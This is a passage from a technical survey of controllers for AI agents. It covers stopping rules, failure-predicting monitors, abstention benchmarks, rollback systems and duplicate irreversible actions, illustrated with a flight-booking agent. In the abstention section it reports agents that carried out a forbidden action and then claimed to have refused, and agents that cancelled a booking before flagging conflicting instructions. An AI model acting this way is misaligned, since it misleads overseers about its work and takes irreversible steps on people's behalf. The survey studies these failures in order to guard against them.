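3. Stop if a judge model's quality score has not risen since the previous draft, after a warm-up period.
4. Stop if the loop has reached six rounds.

In one run, the question was whether cypress and ajuga are both genera. The drafts grew from 16 words to 162, while the distances shrank from 0.144 to 0.027 and then 0.007. The second rule ended the loop after the fourth draft.

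The proof that the loop always ends uses only the fourth rule. The counter rises by one each round, and no setting can switch the cap off. The other rules can end the loop sooner. As with the earlier round limit, each model call still needs its own timeout.

Shrivastava compared the rules on 60 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several passages. One small Llama model served as writer, critic and judge. All the rules used the same recorded drafts, so chance variation in the writing did not cause the differences between them. Six rounds scored 0.670 on a quality scale from 0 to 1.

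| Rule | Average rounds | Tokens compared with six rounds | Change in quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's approval, with the cap | 6.0 | Same | 0.000 |
| Distance between drafts, with the cap | 3.9 | 38% fewer | −0.004 |
| All four rules | 2.4 | 129% more | −0.004 |
| Always three rounds | 3.0 | 53% fewer | +0.001 |
| First draft only | 1.0 | 86% fewer | +0.030 |

The distance rule saved tokens with no detectable loss of quality, but a fixed cap of three rounds saved more. The full set of rules stopped sooner on average than either, but used the most tokens because the judge had to score every draft. The critic's approval never ended a run before the cap. The first draft had the highest average score, although the difference from the score after six rounds could be due to chance. Short factual answers leave little room for improvement, so the rules might perform better on long documents.

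Picking the highest-scoring draft for each question would have raised quality by 0.115. Some of that gain is probably noise, since the highest of several noisy scores tends to be an overestimate. Still, Shrivastava concludes that finding the best draft is harder than stopping early.

Similarity of meaning is a risky stopping signal for a booking agent. "The refund is pending" and "the refund is complete" are nearly the same sentence, but the controller must distinguish them. A run can also converge on a wrong answer, so the controller should record a stall as a reason for stopping, separate from success.

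### Turning a reviewer's scores into a test

Many reviewers can give a score after each step, such as a 35% chance that the run will succeed. An obvious rule is to stop when the score falls below some threshold, but it is hard to know how many good runs the rule would end. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, turn the scores into a test with a limit on that error. The method works with any reviewer and needs no access to the model's internals:

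1. Collect past runs with the reviewer's score after every step and a label for whether the final result was correct. Split them into two halves.
2. On the first half, train a simple classifier for each step. It reads the scores so far and estimates g, the probability that the run will succeed.
3. Convert each estimate into a ratio M, which measures how much better the scores fit a failing run than a successful one.
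4. On the second half, take only the successful runs and record the highest M that each one reached. Set a threshold near the top of these values.
5. In a new run, calculate M after every step and stop if it exceeds the threshold.

The ratio follows from Bayes' rule, where π is the share of past runs that succeeded:

```
M = P(scores so far | run fails) / P(scores so far | run succeeds)
  = (1 − g)/g × π/(1 − π)
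```

If 60% of past runs succeeded and the classifier now gives this run a 20% chance of success, M is 4 × 1.5 = 6, so the scores so far are six times as likely in a failing run as in a successful one.

The fourth step uses each run's highest M because the controller tests M after every step of a run, which gives a successful run many chances to trigger a false alarm. If the highest M stays below the threshold, none of those tests triggers one. If the classifier's ratios were exact, the threshold could come from theory, since stopping only at M ≥ 10 would end at most 10% of successful runs. The ratios are estimates, so the method sets the threshold from real runs.

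The developer chooses a false alarm rate α and a probability δ that the calibration sample was misleading. With probability at least 1 − δ, the test stops at most a share α of successful runs. This requires at least log δ / log(1 − α) successful runs in the second half. For a total allowance of 10%, divided into α = 9% and δ = 1%, the minimum is 49 runs. With fewer, the method sets an infinite threshold and never stops a run. A few hundred calibration runs worked well in the experiments.

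The guarantee assumes that new runs come from the same distribution as the calibration runs, so it may not hold for a new acting model, a changed prompt or a different kind of request. If the reviewer or the classifier is inaccurate, the test still limits false alarms but catches fewer failures.

Even when the reviewer's scores are well calibrated, a low stopping threshold can end many runs that would have succeeded. Sadhuka and colleagues give an example in which 99% of runs score 0.005 and 1% score 0.5, and both scores match the true chance of success. Stopping every run that scores below 0.01 would end about half of the runs that would have succeeded, because low-scoring runs rarely succeed but are 99 times as common as the others.

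E-valuator was tested on six sets of mathematics and question-answering problems, with Claude Sonnet 4 and two tool-using systems as the acting models. The reviewers were fairly weak at ranking successful runs above failing ones, scoring 0.59 to 0.70, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. E-valuator still kept false alarms, meaning successful runs that were stopped, within the chosen limit on all six sets. On HotpotQA with a limit of 40%, it stopped 78% of failing runs and 31% of successful ones. Using the raw scores stopped 84% of failing runs but also 60% of successful ones. Applying the calibrated threshold to the raw scores, without the ratio, stopped 12% of successful runs but only 36% of failing ones.

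Stopping runs early can lower accuracy even when the test works as intended. On MATH, a set of competition problems, E-valuator used 84% of the original tokens, and accuracy fell from 57% to 49%. The test limits how many good runs the controller abandons, but it doesn't protect against false completions. The rule from Hegazy and colleagues does, by limiting how often the controller approves bad work. A booking agent would need some protection against both errors.

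### Leaving a failing run early

Acting models are often slow to detect that they are failing. In *BAGEN* (2026), models had to predict during a run whether they could still finish within their budget. On runs that eventually failed, they predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, their predictions improved mostly after they had spent much of the budget.

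A second model can instead judge whether to give up. *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful* (2025) tried two methods with agents in simulated environments. It either added an instruction that allowed the acting model to exit, or used the same underlying model to run a separate yes-or-no check after every step. More recent monitors learn from past failures. *StopLoss* (2026), for example, predicts the outcome from short windows of actions and results.

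In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a very small model to monitor coding agents. It takes the problem and the agent's last eight steps as input and estimates whether the run will fail. The table shows results for Qwen3.6-27B on software problems from SWE-bench Verified. AgentStop, an earlier monitor, uses token probabilities and repeated steps. The last method in the table uses only the number of steps taken so far.

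| Successful runs it may stop | Monitor | Failing runs caught | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | FailFast | 30.5% | 20.4% |
| 5% | AgentStop | 21.0% | 12.5% |
| 5% | Step count | 19.8% | 11.4% |
| 25% | FailFast | 68.3% | 49.0% |
| 25% | AgentStop | 54.5% | 37.2% |
| 25% | Step count | 50.9% | 33.7% |

The step count predicts failure surprisingly well because failing runs tend to be longer, so any learned monitor should have to beat this baseline. A monitor with 4 billion parameters did no better than the one with 0.6 billion, so a strong reviewing model may be unnecessary for predicting failure.

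A controller can use the savings for another attempt. With the looser 25% limit, restarting from scratch raised the share of solved problems only from 66.6% to 66.8%, because some of the runs it replaced would have succeeded. When the new run could inspect and apply the old run's code changes, the share rose to 71.8%. The new run did not have to use these changes, and it did not receive the old conversation, which might have led it to repeat the same mistake. This version used 44% more tokens than a single ordinary run.

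The best response to a warning depends on its cause. A fresh attempt may help if an easy task has gone badly, but it is probably a waste if the task is beyond the model. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) therefore tests how well monitors distinguish successful from failed runs of the same model on the same task. A monitor that had only learned to recognise hard tasks could not tell these runs apart. Wang, Lyu and colleagues trained their monitor partly on such pairs. With a 15% limit on false stops, it caught 58.1% of failing runs, but only 44.9% when the recent steps were hidden, so it was using more than the difficulty of the task.

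### Recognising a task that should not be done

For some tasks, giving up is the correct result. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) divides them by what is wrong and when the agent could know. The booking examples here are invented:

| Type of task | Booking example | When the evidence appears |
|---|---|---|
| Infeasible | The agent has no tool for changing bookings | In the request or at the start |
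| Ambiguous | The passenger asks for Thursday but gives Friday's date | In the request |
| Trap | The booking looks normal, but its fare rules forbid changes | During the run |

A controller can check for missing tools before the first round, but to catch a trap it has to let the agent investigate first, then stop the agent before it acts on a false assumption.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested whether agents abstain when they should, using 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differed by one change to the request, the tools or the environment, which meant that the agent should refuse or ask about one of them. An agent passed a pair only if it handled both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acted or always refused would score zero. Across 17 models, agents acted correctly on 80.6% of the normal tasks and abstained correctly on 59.1% of the others. The best model,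 Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs.

Agents that were better at completing tasks were not better at judging when to refuse them. Within each model, success on one half of a pair was almost unrelated to success on the other. Missing tools were the easiest problem to recognise, and conflicting evidence was the hardest. When the problem appeared during the run, in 74% of the failures the agent carried on after a tool result had revealed it. A reviewing model with a narrow question, such as "does any result so far rule this out?", might help in these cases, but Liu and colleagues did not test that arrangement.

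In another 17.8% of the runs where the agent should have abstained, it took no harmful action but never said it was refusing. A controller that treats a reply without a tool call as the end of the task would record these runs as finished. The agent needs an explicit "give up" verdict with a reason, so a person can supply the missing information or choose another flight.

In the worst failures, which were rarer and occurred in 2.6% of the runs, the agent carried out the action it should have withheld and then claimed to have refused. In a related case, seven models cancelled a passenger's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, and by then giving up could no longer restore the original booking.

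## Rolling back to an earlier state

A controller can roll the run back to a checkpoint from before the mistake instead of ending the run. To do better on the second attempt, the agent needs both the restored environment and some knowledge of what went wrong.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to repair a software library for FITS, a format for astronomical images, and then catalogue a folder of FITS files. Six of the files were deliberately broken to test that the library rejects bad input, and the agent had to leave them unchanged. It repaired the library but ran the catalogue program in the wrong mode, which overwrote the six broken files with valid ones.

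One agent carried on after the catalogue command had overwritten the original files. It made new broken files, which the library correctly rejected, but their contents differed from the originals, and the run ended with nine of ten requirements met. A note saying "do not use that mode" can change the next command, but it can't restore overwritten data. A second agent started over after each failure, which restored the files but discarded the finished library repairs. It restarted 26 times without meeting every requirement. A third agent returned to the point just before the catalogue command, with a note about the mode, and met all ten.

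If the system restores the state without adding a note, the model receives the same input as before, so it will probably make the same choice. A repeat was especially likely here because Zhuang and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0, which makes a model pick its most probable next word.

Each part's contribution was measured on MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering assignments. Each assignment has 5 to 12 requirements that the agent can't read. When the agent submits its work, a program checks the work against them in order and reports the first one that fails. The acting model was GPT-5.4.

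| What happened after a failure | Assignments completed |
|---|---|
| Files and conversation restored, note added | 87.8% |
| Files restored, note added, conversation left as it was | 65.9% |
| Nothing restored; the agent carried on | 62.2% |
| Files and conversation restored, no note | 51.2% |
| Conversation restored, note added, files left as they were | 43.9% |

Two of the partial rollbacks did worse than continuing without a rollback. The last row shows the worst result, probably because the restored conversation describes files that have since changed.

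### Five designs

A system that rolls back has to decide when to do it, which checkpoint to return to and what knowledge to keep. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Rollback-Induced Reflection (RIR) that has a separate mechanism for each decision.

Three systems from 2025 handle fewer of these decisions explicitly. BacktrackAgent (Wu, Gao and colleagues, *BacktrackAgent*, 2025) operates phone apps and can undo its latest action. WebRollback (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, *Enhancing Web Agents with Explicit Rollback Mechanisms*, 2025) browses websites and can return to any earlier page. GA-Rollback (Li, Chen and colleagues, *Generator-Assistant Stepwise Rollback Framework for Large Language Model Agent*, 2025) pairs an acting model with a reviewing "assistant".

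| System | What starts a review or rollback | Choice of checkpoint | What the next attempt keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| BacktrackAgent | A check after every action | Always one step back | The actions already tried at that step |
| WebRollback | A check after every action | A model picks any earlier page | A written lesson |
| GA-Rollback | A check after every action, with a delay at the start of household tasks | The assistant identifies the earliest wrong action | The assistant's feedback and past mistakes |
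| AgentRewind | The acting model's own decision | The acting model picks from a list | All its notes from earlier attempts |
| RIR | The acting model's request or a schedule | A selector chooses in two stages | A memory with four fields |

### When to roll back

Reviewing every action catches mistakes early but slows the agent. BacktrackAgent runs at about half the speed of the same agent without these reviews. After each action, a rule checks that the action was valid and that the screen changed. A trained model then judges whether the new screen brings the task closer to completion, and another model call rewrites any action that fails either check.

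On Mobile3M, a collection of recorded phone-app screens, this raised task success from 48.5% to 54.1%. Almost all of the gain came from the trained judge. The checks flagged 11.3% of actions, and three quarters of those were wrong. Rewriting corrected 2.4% of all actions but introduced errors into 0.8% that had been correct. Another 11.0% of all actions were wrong but passed the checks. The judge also needed to see the action's actual result. When Wu and colleagues gave it only the screen from before the action, with the chosen button marked, the gain fell from 5.65 percentage points to 0.70.

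Reviews can also come too soon. An agent searching a house for a soap bottle may have to open several empty cupboards, and a reviewer may mistake this for failure. GA-Rollback therefore delays its assistant's review in ALFWorld, the household text game, until the acting model has taken six actions. Without that delay, the success rate fell from 88.1% to 80.6%. Longer delays also lowered the success rate, because the assistant then had to find the error in a longer history.

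RIR combines two triggers. The acting model has a rollback tool that takes a reason as its only argument. Calling the tool only requests a review and can't change the environment. If the agent has done nothing since the last rollback, the controller refuses the request without consulting a model, since going back would change nothing. Otherwise the reviewing model decides. If it declines, the tool returns the reviewing model's reason to the acting model.

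The second trigger is a schedule, for cases where the acting model doesn't recognise that it is stuck. At each review that ends in "continue", the reviewing model also gives an urgency ρ between 0 and 1. The controller uses it to set the number of actions before the next scheduled review:

```
L = L_min + (1 − ρ)(L_max − L_min)
```

Yu and colleagues set the minimum interval between reviews (L_min) to 4 actions and the maximum (L_max) to 8, and start with an interval of 6. The next review comes after four actions if the urgency is 1, and after eight if it is 0. If a run may be going wrong, the reviewer can thus schedule an earlier review without ending the attempt.

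Suppose the booking agent drafts the passenger's change in its own file before it sends anything to the airline or processes any payment. The passenger has also booked a bus to Orly, one of Paris's two main airports.

| Action | Result |
|---|---|
| 0. Look up the booking | Tuesday flight from Orly, with the bus to Orly |
| 1. Search for Thursday flights from Paris | 09:10 from Charles de Gaulle and 11:40 from Orly, both €340 |
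| 2. Put the 09:10 flight in the draft | Saved |
| 3. Add seat 14C | Saved |
| 4. Check the draft | "Transfer does not match flight" |
| 5. Check the draft again | Same message |

The first scheduled review comes now, after six actions. RIR instructs the reviewer to look first for something the failed action still needs, such as a missing preparation step. If the acting model can supply it from its current state, the run should continue. The reviewer should order a rollback when the agent is repeating itself without learning anything or when an earlier choice blocks the task, and both are true here. If the reviewer thought the acting model was about to correct the draft, it could answer "continue" with an urgency of 0.75, and the next review would come after five more actions.

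Yu and colleagues compared the triggers on 271 tasks from ScienceWorld, a text game of school science experiments. The table gives the share of tasks each version completed with each of three models.

| Trigger | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request only | 34.32% | 73.43% | 73.43% |
| Fixed schedule only | 33.58% | 74.54% | 73.80% |
| Adaptive schedule only | 34.32% | 72.32% | 70.11% |
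| Request and fixed schedule | 36.90% | 69.00% | 76.38% |
| Request and adaptive schedule (RIR) | 36.67% | 76.75% | 79.70% |

With DeepSeek-V3, combining requests with a fixed schedule led to more reviews per task than RIR (7.79 against 7.08) and more rollbacks, but fewer completed tasks, so more reviewing is not always better. The evidence for the adaptive schedule's formula is weaker. On its own, the adaptive schedule did worse than the fixed one with both DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3.8-27B, and it helped those models only when combined with requests. With Qwen3-14B, the two combined versions differed by less than one task in 271.

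### Letting the acting model start the recovery

AgentRewind has no reviewing model, so the acting model decides whether to go back. It has one tool that lists up to 80 earlier points in the run and another that returns to one of them with a note. When MettleBench's checking program rejects a submission, the feedback includes evidence of the failure and a prompt to choose between repairing the current work and going back.

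| Strategy on MettleBench | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on after a failure | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Restart with a record of past failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Carry on, with a second model vetoing unsafe actions | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

Adding a second model can hurt performance. In the veto strategy, a small safety monitor read each proposed action before it ran and blocked those it considered unsafe. With GPT-5.4, this nearly halved the success rate.

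AgentRewind's lead over restarting was statistically significant for GPT-5.4 but not for GPT-5.4 mini. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, AgentRewind completed 83.1%, an agent that carried on completed 78.7%, and one that restarted completed 70.8%. AgentRewind completed only four more tasks than the agent that carried on.

Zhuang and colleagues also tested recovery separately from the rest of the run. They took 50 runs that had failed the same requirement five times in a row and continued each in two copies, one that could only carry on and one that could also go back. Both copies received the same account of the failure and a request to try something different. Four of the 50 copies that could only carry on recovered, compared with 15 of the 50 that could also go back. This is good evidence for rollback once an outside check has found a failure. The test did not measure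 how well a model would recognise a failing run without that check, and Zhuang and colleagues list this dependence on outside validation as a limitation.

### Which checkpoint to return to

Going back too far discards good work, and not going back far enough keeps the obstacle. RIR's rule is to return to the latest checkpoint that no longer contains the obstacle:

```
r* = the largest i in [l, u] for which checkpoint i is free of the obstacle
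```

Checkpoint i is the state just before action i. A selector, which is another call to the same model, reads the run and the reviewer's diagnosis and proposes a narrow range of checkpoints, from l to u. It then compares short descriptions of the checkpoints in that range. Each description includes the agent's state, such as what it is holding, and how often the run has returned to that checkpoint.

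In the booking run, the drafts in checkpoints 3, 4 and 5 all include the flight from Charles de Gaulle. Restoring the draft from checkpoint 2, the latest one without that flight, removes the flight and seat 14C but keeps the search results. If the acting model instead replaced the flight in the current draft, it might leave in seat 14C, which belongs to a different aircraft.

A rollback can work even when the diagnosis is wrong. In one ScienceWorld run, the agent tried to pick up a battery while in a different room. The game rejected the command as an unknown action, and both the agent and the reviewing model attributed the error to the command's wording. The selector chose a checkpoint for another reason, and that checkpoint happened to put the agent back in the room with the battery, where the same command worked.

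BacktrackAgent can only go back one step, while WebRollback can go back several pages at once. With Llama-3.3-70B, WebRollback completed 44.3% of tasks on WebVoyager, a benchmark of live websites. An agent without the added rollback steps completed 38.1%, and a search that kept jumping to the page with the highest score completed 39.8%. WebRollback changed course 3.2 times per task, compared with 5.3 for the search. With Qwen2.5-72B, its lead over the agent without rollback steps was only 2.3 points, within the variation between runs.

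The systems also restore states differently. WebRollback reloads the web address it recorded for the earlier page, which may not undo the agent's changes to the site. GA-Rollback resets the environment and repeats the earlier actions, and RIR does the same in the two text games. AgentRewind saves the workspace files after every model call and tool call, so it can restore them without rerunning the earlier commands. Like the others, it can't undo effects on outside services.

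Yu and colleagues tested the choice of checkpoint on ScienceWorld while keeping the reviews and the memory the same:

| Where the run resumes | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| No rollback, memory only | 33.95% | 75.64% |
| Always at the start | 35.79% | 71.59% |
| At a checkpoint the selector picks in one stage | 36.16% | 71.96% |
| At a checkpoint the selector picks in two stages (RIR) | 36.67% | 79.70% |

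With the stronger model, rolling back to a badly chosen checkpoint was worse than never rolling back.

### A larger choice is not a better result

These numbers help to interpret a theorem that Yu and colleagues prove about RIR. Let V* be the highest success rate that any rule for choosing checkpoints could reach. A system that may return to any checkpoint can copy every choice of a system that may return only to the start. With the same models, budgets and memory options, it follows that:

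```
V*(any checkpoint) ≥ V*(start only)
```

The proof compares the best possible rules but doesn't show how close a real selector comes to them. Suppose a restart leads to success 60% of the time, and two other checkpoints become available, one with an 80% chance of success and one with a 20% chance. The best attainable success rate rises from 60% to 80%. But a selector that can't tell the two new checkpoints apart, and picks each half the time, succeeds only 50% of the time, which is worse than always restarting.

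Similarly, with Qwen3.8-27B, the agent completed fewer tasks using the one-stage selector than with no rollback, even though the selector could pick any checkpoint. Yu and colleagues call the theorem "a capacity statement rather than a performance guarantee", so the case for RIR rests on the experiments.

### What knowledge to keep

Some of what the agent learned before a rollback is still true afterwards, and some isn't. That the bus goes to Orly remains true. That the draft contains seat 14C does not. RIR keeps its memory outside the checkpoints, so a rollback doesn't erase it, and divides it into four fields:

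| Field | What it stores | After the rollback in the booking run |
|---|---|---|
| G, task objective | The goal, which never changes | Move the passenger to Thursday and refund €80 |
| E, environment model | Observed facts, options ruled out and what each action requires | The flight must leave from the airport the bus serves |
| H, attempt history | Results that earlier attempts reached, and how | The first attempt saved a complete draft with a €340 flight |
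| F, failure analysis | Why the latest attempt failed, and under what conditions | The draft failed its check while it held the flight from Charles de Gaulle |

The reviewing model adds to E at each review. After a decision to roll back, another model call reads the steps that the run is about to discard, adds to H and replaces F. No field describes the present state, because the restored checkpoint does that. The entry in H records the past, so the agent shouldn't conclude from it that a complete draft exists now.

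The condition in F also matters. Without it, a lesson such as "the draft check rejects Thursday flights" would steer the agent away from the 11:40 flight, which is the solution. RIR's instructions prohibit such general claims, but the model sometimes makes them anyway. In one ALFWorld run, the agent had to put a clean cloth on a countertop. It picked up a hand towel, which filled its only free hand, and after that every attempt to pick something up returned "Nothing happens." The model attributed the failures to the objects rather than to the agent's full hand, and the memory came to list the cloth as something the agent couldn't take.

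The first rollbacks in that run returned to states where the agent was still holding the towel. The fourth returned to the start, where its hand was empty, but the agent picked up the towel again while its memory still contained a warning to avoid the cloth. The run used all 100 of its steps. Six of its nine rollbacks went to the same checkpoint, partly because the selector misinterpreted its instructions and gave priority to checkpoints the run had already returned to more often. A few lines of ordinary code could have compared the number of returns correctly.

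A lesson can also be plausible but useless. In a ScienceWorld run, the agent had to make red paper, and the recipe was to mix paper with red paint. Its first attempt to pick up the paper failed, and the lesson saved to memory was that it needed the correct name or method. Over 14 rollbacks, the agent read the recipe 13 times and tried 39 variations on looking at the paper or picking it up, but it never tried to mix anything. A controller could detect this by checking whether the first actions after a rollback differ from those of the previous attempt.

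On average, the memory and the rollback worked better together than either did alone. The table again gives ScienceWorld results. The first row is ReAct, the basic loop with no recovery mechanism.

| Version | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 31.37% | 67.89% | 70.11% |
| Reflection only | 33.95% | 70.48% | 75.64% |
| Rollback only | 35.42% | 69.37% | 74.17% |
| Both (RIR) | 36.67% | 76.75% | 79.70% |

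With DeepSeek-V3, each part alone added less than three points, and the two together added nearly nine. With both, the agent solved about 17 more of the 271 tasks than with reflection alone.

### Results across benchmarks

Yu and colleagues also ran RIR on ALFWorld and GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, code and file handling. In their version of Reflexion, the agent gets two complete trials and writes advice to itself between them.

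| Model | Method | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | ReAct | 67.16% | 31.37% | 19.08% |
| | Reflexion | 74.63% | 35.38% | 21.71% |
| | GA-Rollback | 77.61% | 26.94% | 18.42% |
| | RIR | 81.30% | 36.67% | 23.03% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | ReAct | 85.82% | 67.89% | 34.87% |
| | Reflexion | 77.61% | 62.36% | 34.21% |
| | GA-Rollback | 62.69% | 53.51% | 26.97% |
| | RIR | 94.03% | 76.75% | 37.50% |
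| Qwen3.8-27B | ReAct | 96.27% | 70.11% | 49.34% |
| | Reflexion | 97.01% | 70.85% | 52.63% |
| | GA-Rollback | 89.55% | 72.32% | 48.03% |
| | RIR | 99.25% | 79.70% | 50.66% |

RIR came first in eight of the nine settings. In the ninth, GAIA with Qwen3.8-27B, Reflexion won by about two points. Yu and colleagues attribute this partly to the 24-step limit, which leaves little room to explore after a rollback. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that WebRollback had almost no advantage with a budget of eight steps, but that its advantage grew with larger budgets. The comparison on GAIA may also have favoured Reflexion, because the 24-step limit applied to each of its two trials separately.

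Rollbacks alone can't explain why GA-Rollback finished 23 points behind ReAct with DeepSeek-V3 on ALFWorld. It rolled back only 0.22 times per task, so at most 22% of the tasks can have included a rollback. GA-Rollback's acting model also normally issues actions without first writing out its reasoning, unlike a ReAct agent. In tests by Li and colleagues, GA-Rollback raised success with Qwen2.5-14B on WebShop, a simulated online shop, from 34.0% to 41.2%. It used about 34,100 tokens per task, compared with 5,400 for the acting model alone. Reflexion reached 39.6% with 7,200 tokens.

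Within each setting, Yu and colleagues used the same model for acting, reviewing, selecting checkpoints and writing the memory, so RIR's gains can't come from a stronger reviewer. Extra model calls are a more plausible explanation, but they can't account for all of the gains. On ScienceWorld with DeepSeek-V3, RIR made almost ten calls per task, while the rollback-only version made nearly twelve and did much worse.

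A stronger reviewer might still help. Li and colleagues kept Qwen2.5-14B as the acting model and changed only the size of GA-Rollback's assistant. In the Game of 24, the agent must combine four numbers to make 24.

| Assistant | Game of 24 | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4% | 78.3% | 34.0% |
| 0.5 billion parameters | 6.8% | 82.8% | 38.4% |
| 14 billion, same as the acting model | 17.2% | 88.1% | 41.2% |
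| 72 billion | 19.4% | 90.3% | 44.0% |

An assistant the same size as the acting model gave most of the improvement, and one five times larger added two or three more points. Even the smallest assistant helped, although a model that small is unlikely to judge a 14-billion-parameter model's work well. Part of its benefit may come simply from rollbacks giving the acting model another try.

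## Actions that a rollback cannot undo

The draft in the last example was easy to restore because it was the booking agent's own file. But once the payment service has refunded €80 to the passenger's card, going back to an earlier checkpoint changes the agent's record without bringing back the money.

### What a checkpoint covers

A run leaves traces in three places. The agent's record contains the messages, tool results and verdicts. The local environment contains the files and running processes on the machine where the agent works. Outside services, such as the airline's booking system, hold data that the agent can change only by sending requests.

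*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares what its system restores with what existing tools do. The table below shows three rows from that comparison, plus AgentRewind.

| System | Agent's record | Local files | Running processes | Outside services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | No | No | No |
| AgentRewind | Yes | The workspace folder | No | No |
| Podman, a container tool | No | Yes | Yes | No |
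| Planarian | Adds a note about the restored state | Yes | Yes | Only with undo logic for that service |

LangGraph's checkpoints cover only the agent's record, and a run that restarts from a checkpoint repeats the requests it made to outside services after that point. According to LangChain's *Use time-travel*, an agent nested inside a larger graph counts as a single step by default. Restarting from before that step therefore repeats everything the nested agent did, including requests that had succeeded.

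A request can also go out twice without a rollback. According to LangChain's *Durable execution*, a graph that resumes after a crash starts at the beginning of the node where it stopped. If one node sends the refund and then crashes while emailing the passenger, the resumed node sends the refund again. To prevent this, a developer can wrap each operation in a "task", whose result LangGraph saves and reuses on resuming. However, a task that started but didn't finish may still run again, according to LangChain's *Functional API overview*.

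### How the passenger gets two refunds

Suppose the booking agent has moved the passenger to Thursday and the refund comes next:

1. The controller saves a checkpoint.
2. The acting model writes a request to refund €80, with the note "fare difference" and the reference R-5831. The payment service sends the money.
3. The email tool crashes the run, and the controller restores the checkpoint.
4. The restored record shows a changed flight and no refund. The acting model writes a new request for €80, with the note "refund for flight change" and the reference R-2067.
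5. The payment service has no record of R-2067, so it sends another €80.

A reviewing model that reads only the transcript will find one refund and approve the run. Only the payment service's records show both.

Many services try to prevent such duplicates with an idempotency key, an identifier that the caller attaches to a request. The service stores the identifier with its reply. If the same identifier arrives again, perhaps because the network lost the reply, the service returns the stored reply without repeating the action. This works for conventional programs because they can save a request and resend it unchanged.

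After a rollback, an agent's model writes the request again from scratch. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that rounding differences on graphics processors can change a model's output even at temperature 0. Even a perfectly repeatable model might not solve the problem, because a good rollback changes the model's input by adding a note about what went wrong. Calculating the identifier from the request's text also fails, because the two notes in the example differ.

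### Duplicate actions in practice

Zheng and colleagues collected reports of repeated or leftover tool effects from users and developers of 12 agent frameworks and tools. They counted at least 45 issues, including at least eight for LangGraph. CrewAI had resent emails, and retries in n8n, an automation platform, had charged customers repeatedly. None of the frameworks guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once.

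Some of these issues don't involve checkpoints. In Claude Code, for example, a tool ran twice after the user approved it. The counts also depend on how many people use each framework and report problems, so they don't show which framework is least reliable.

Zheng and colleagues tested restoration by running Claude Code with the model Qwen3-32B against simulated services, including a bank that checked for repeated identifiers. They placed the checkpoint just before the irreversible action. All ten restored runs carried out the action twice, while none of the ten runs without a checkpoint did. The experiment shows that the bank's protection can fail, but it doesn't measure how often deployed agents pay twice, because the checkpoint was always in the worst possible place.

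A restored record can also contain an approval that the agent has already used. Suppose a supervisor approves one large refund and the agent issues it. If the controller then restores the run to the moment after the approval, the agent may use the same approval for a different refund. In the tests, a service that checked only whether an approval was genuine accepted a used one both times, while a service that kept its own list of used approvals rejected every reuse.

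Zheng and colleagues propose a remedy, ACRFence, which records irreversible tool calls in a log that survives a rollback. After a rollback, a small model compares each new call with the log. It ignores details that normally vary, such as timestamps and reference numbers, and checks those that express intent, such as the amount and the recipient.

| New call | Response |
|---|---|
| The same refund under a new reference | Return the logged reply without sending anything |
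| A different amount or recipient | Block the call, show the log and require an explicit new branch |
| A call that relies on a used approval | Inform the agent before it makes the call |

Zheng and colleagues have not yet implemented ACRFence, and they acknowledge that the comparing model could misjudge a call. For example, if two relatives on one booking are each due an €80 refund to the same card, the model might treat the second refund as a repeat of the first. For a refund tool, ordinary code can compare passenger numbers and amounts instead. The model is more useful for tools whose arguments the developer can't anticipate.

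No general solution seems to exist yet. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) found no mechanism that ties arbitrary outside effects to agent checkpoints. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, found any kind of rollback in only 27 of 435 works. Developers therefore have to protect each tool separately, which they can do in three main ways.

### Identifiers fixed by the controller

The simplest protection is to take the identifier out of the model's hands:

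```
refund(passenger, request, amount):
    key   = passenger + "/" + request + "/refund"
    entry = ledger[key]            # the ledger is outside every checkpoint

    if entry exists and entry.amount differs from amount:
        return "needs review"
    if entry has a reply:
        return entry.reply

    save amount in ledger[key]
    reply = send the refund to the payment service with this key
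    save reply in ledger[key]
    return reply
```

The controller numbers each request from the passenger as it arrives and supplies the passenger and request numbers itself, so the acting model chooses only the amount. After a restoration, the code calculates the same key, finds the earlier reply and returns it. If the passenger asks for another change next week, that request gets a new number, so a legitimate second refund can go through.

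The code saves the refund amount to the ledger before sending the refund, and saves the payment service's reply afterward. If the run crashes after the money has gone out but before the reply is saved, the ledger entry contains an amount and no reply. The code then sends the refund again under the same key, and the service returns its stored reply instead of paying again. If the service doesn't accept such keys or doesn't keep them long enough, the code has to search for an existing refund before sending one.

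### Holding an action until review

A controller can also delay the action, so that a rollback has nothing outside to undo:

1. The acting model calls the refund tool. The controller puts the request in a queue and replies that the refund is ready but not sent.
2. If a rollback happens now, the controller deletes the queued request.
3. Otherwise, code checks the amount against the two fares and the recipient against the original card. The reviewing model checks that the passenger asked for this change.
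4. The controller sends the exact request that passed the review, under a fixed key.

Holding a request in a queue only works while no later step needs its result. The refund can wait until the end of the run, but the flight change can't wait long because another customer may take the €340 seat. The refund also depends on the flight change going through. A developer can reduce the risk by putting the steps that are hardest to reverse last. The queue offers no protection once the controller has sent the request.

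### Compensating actions

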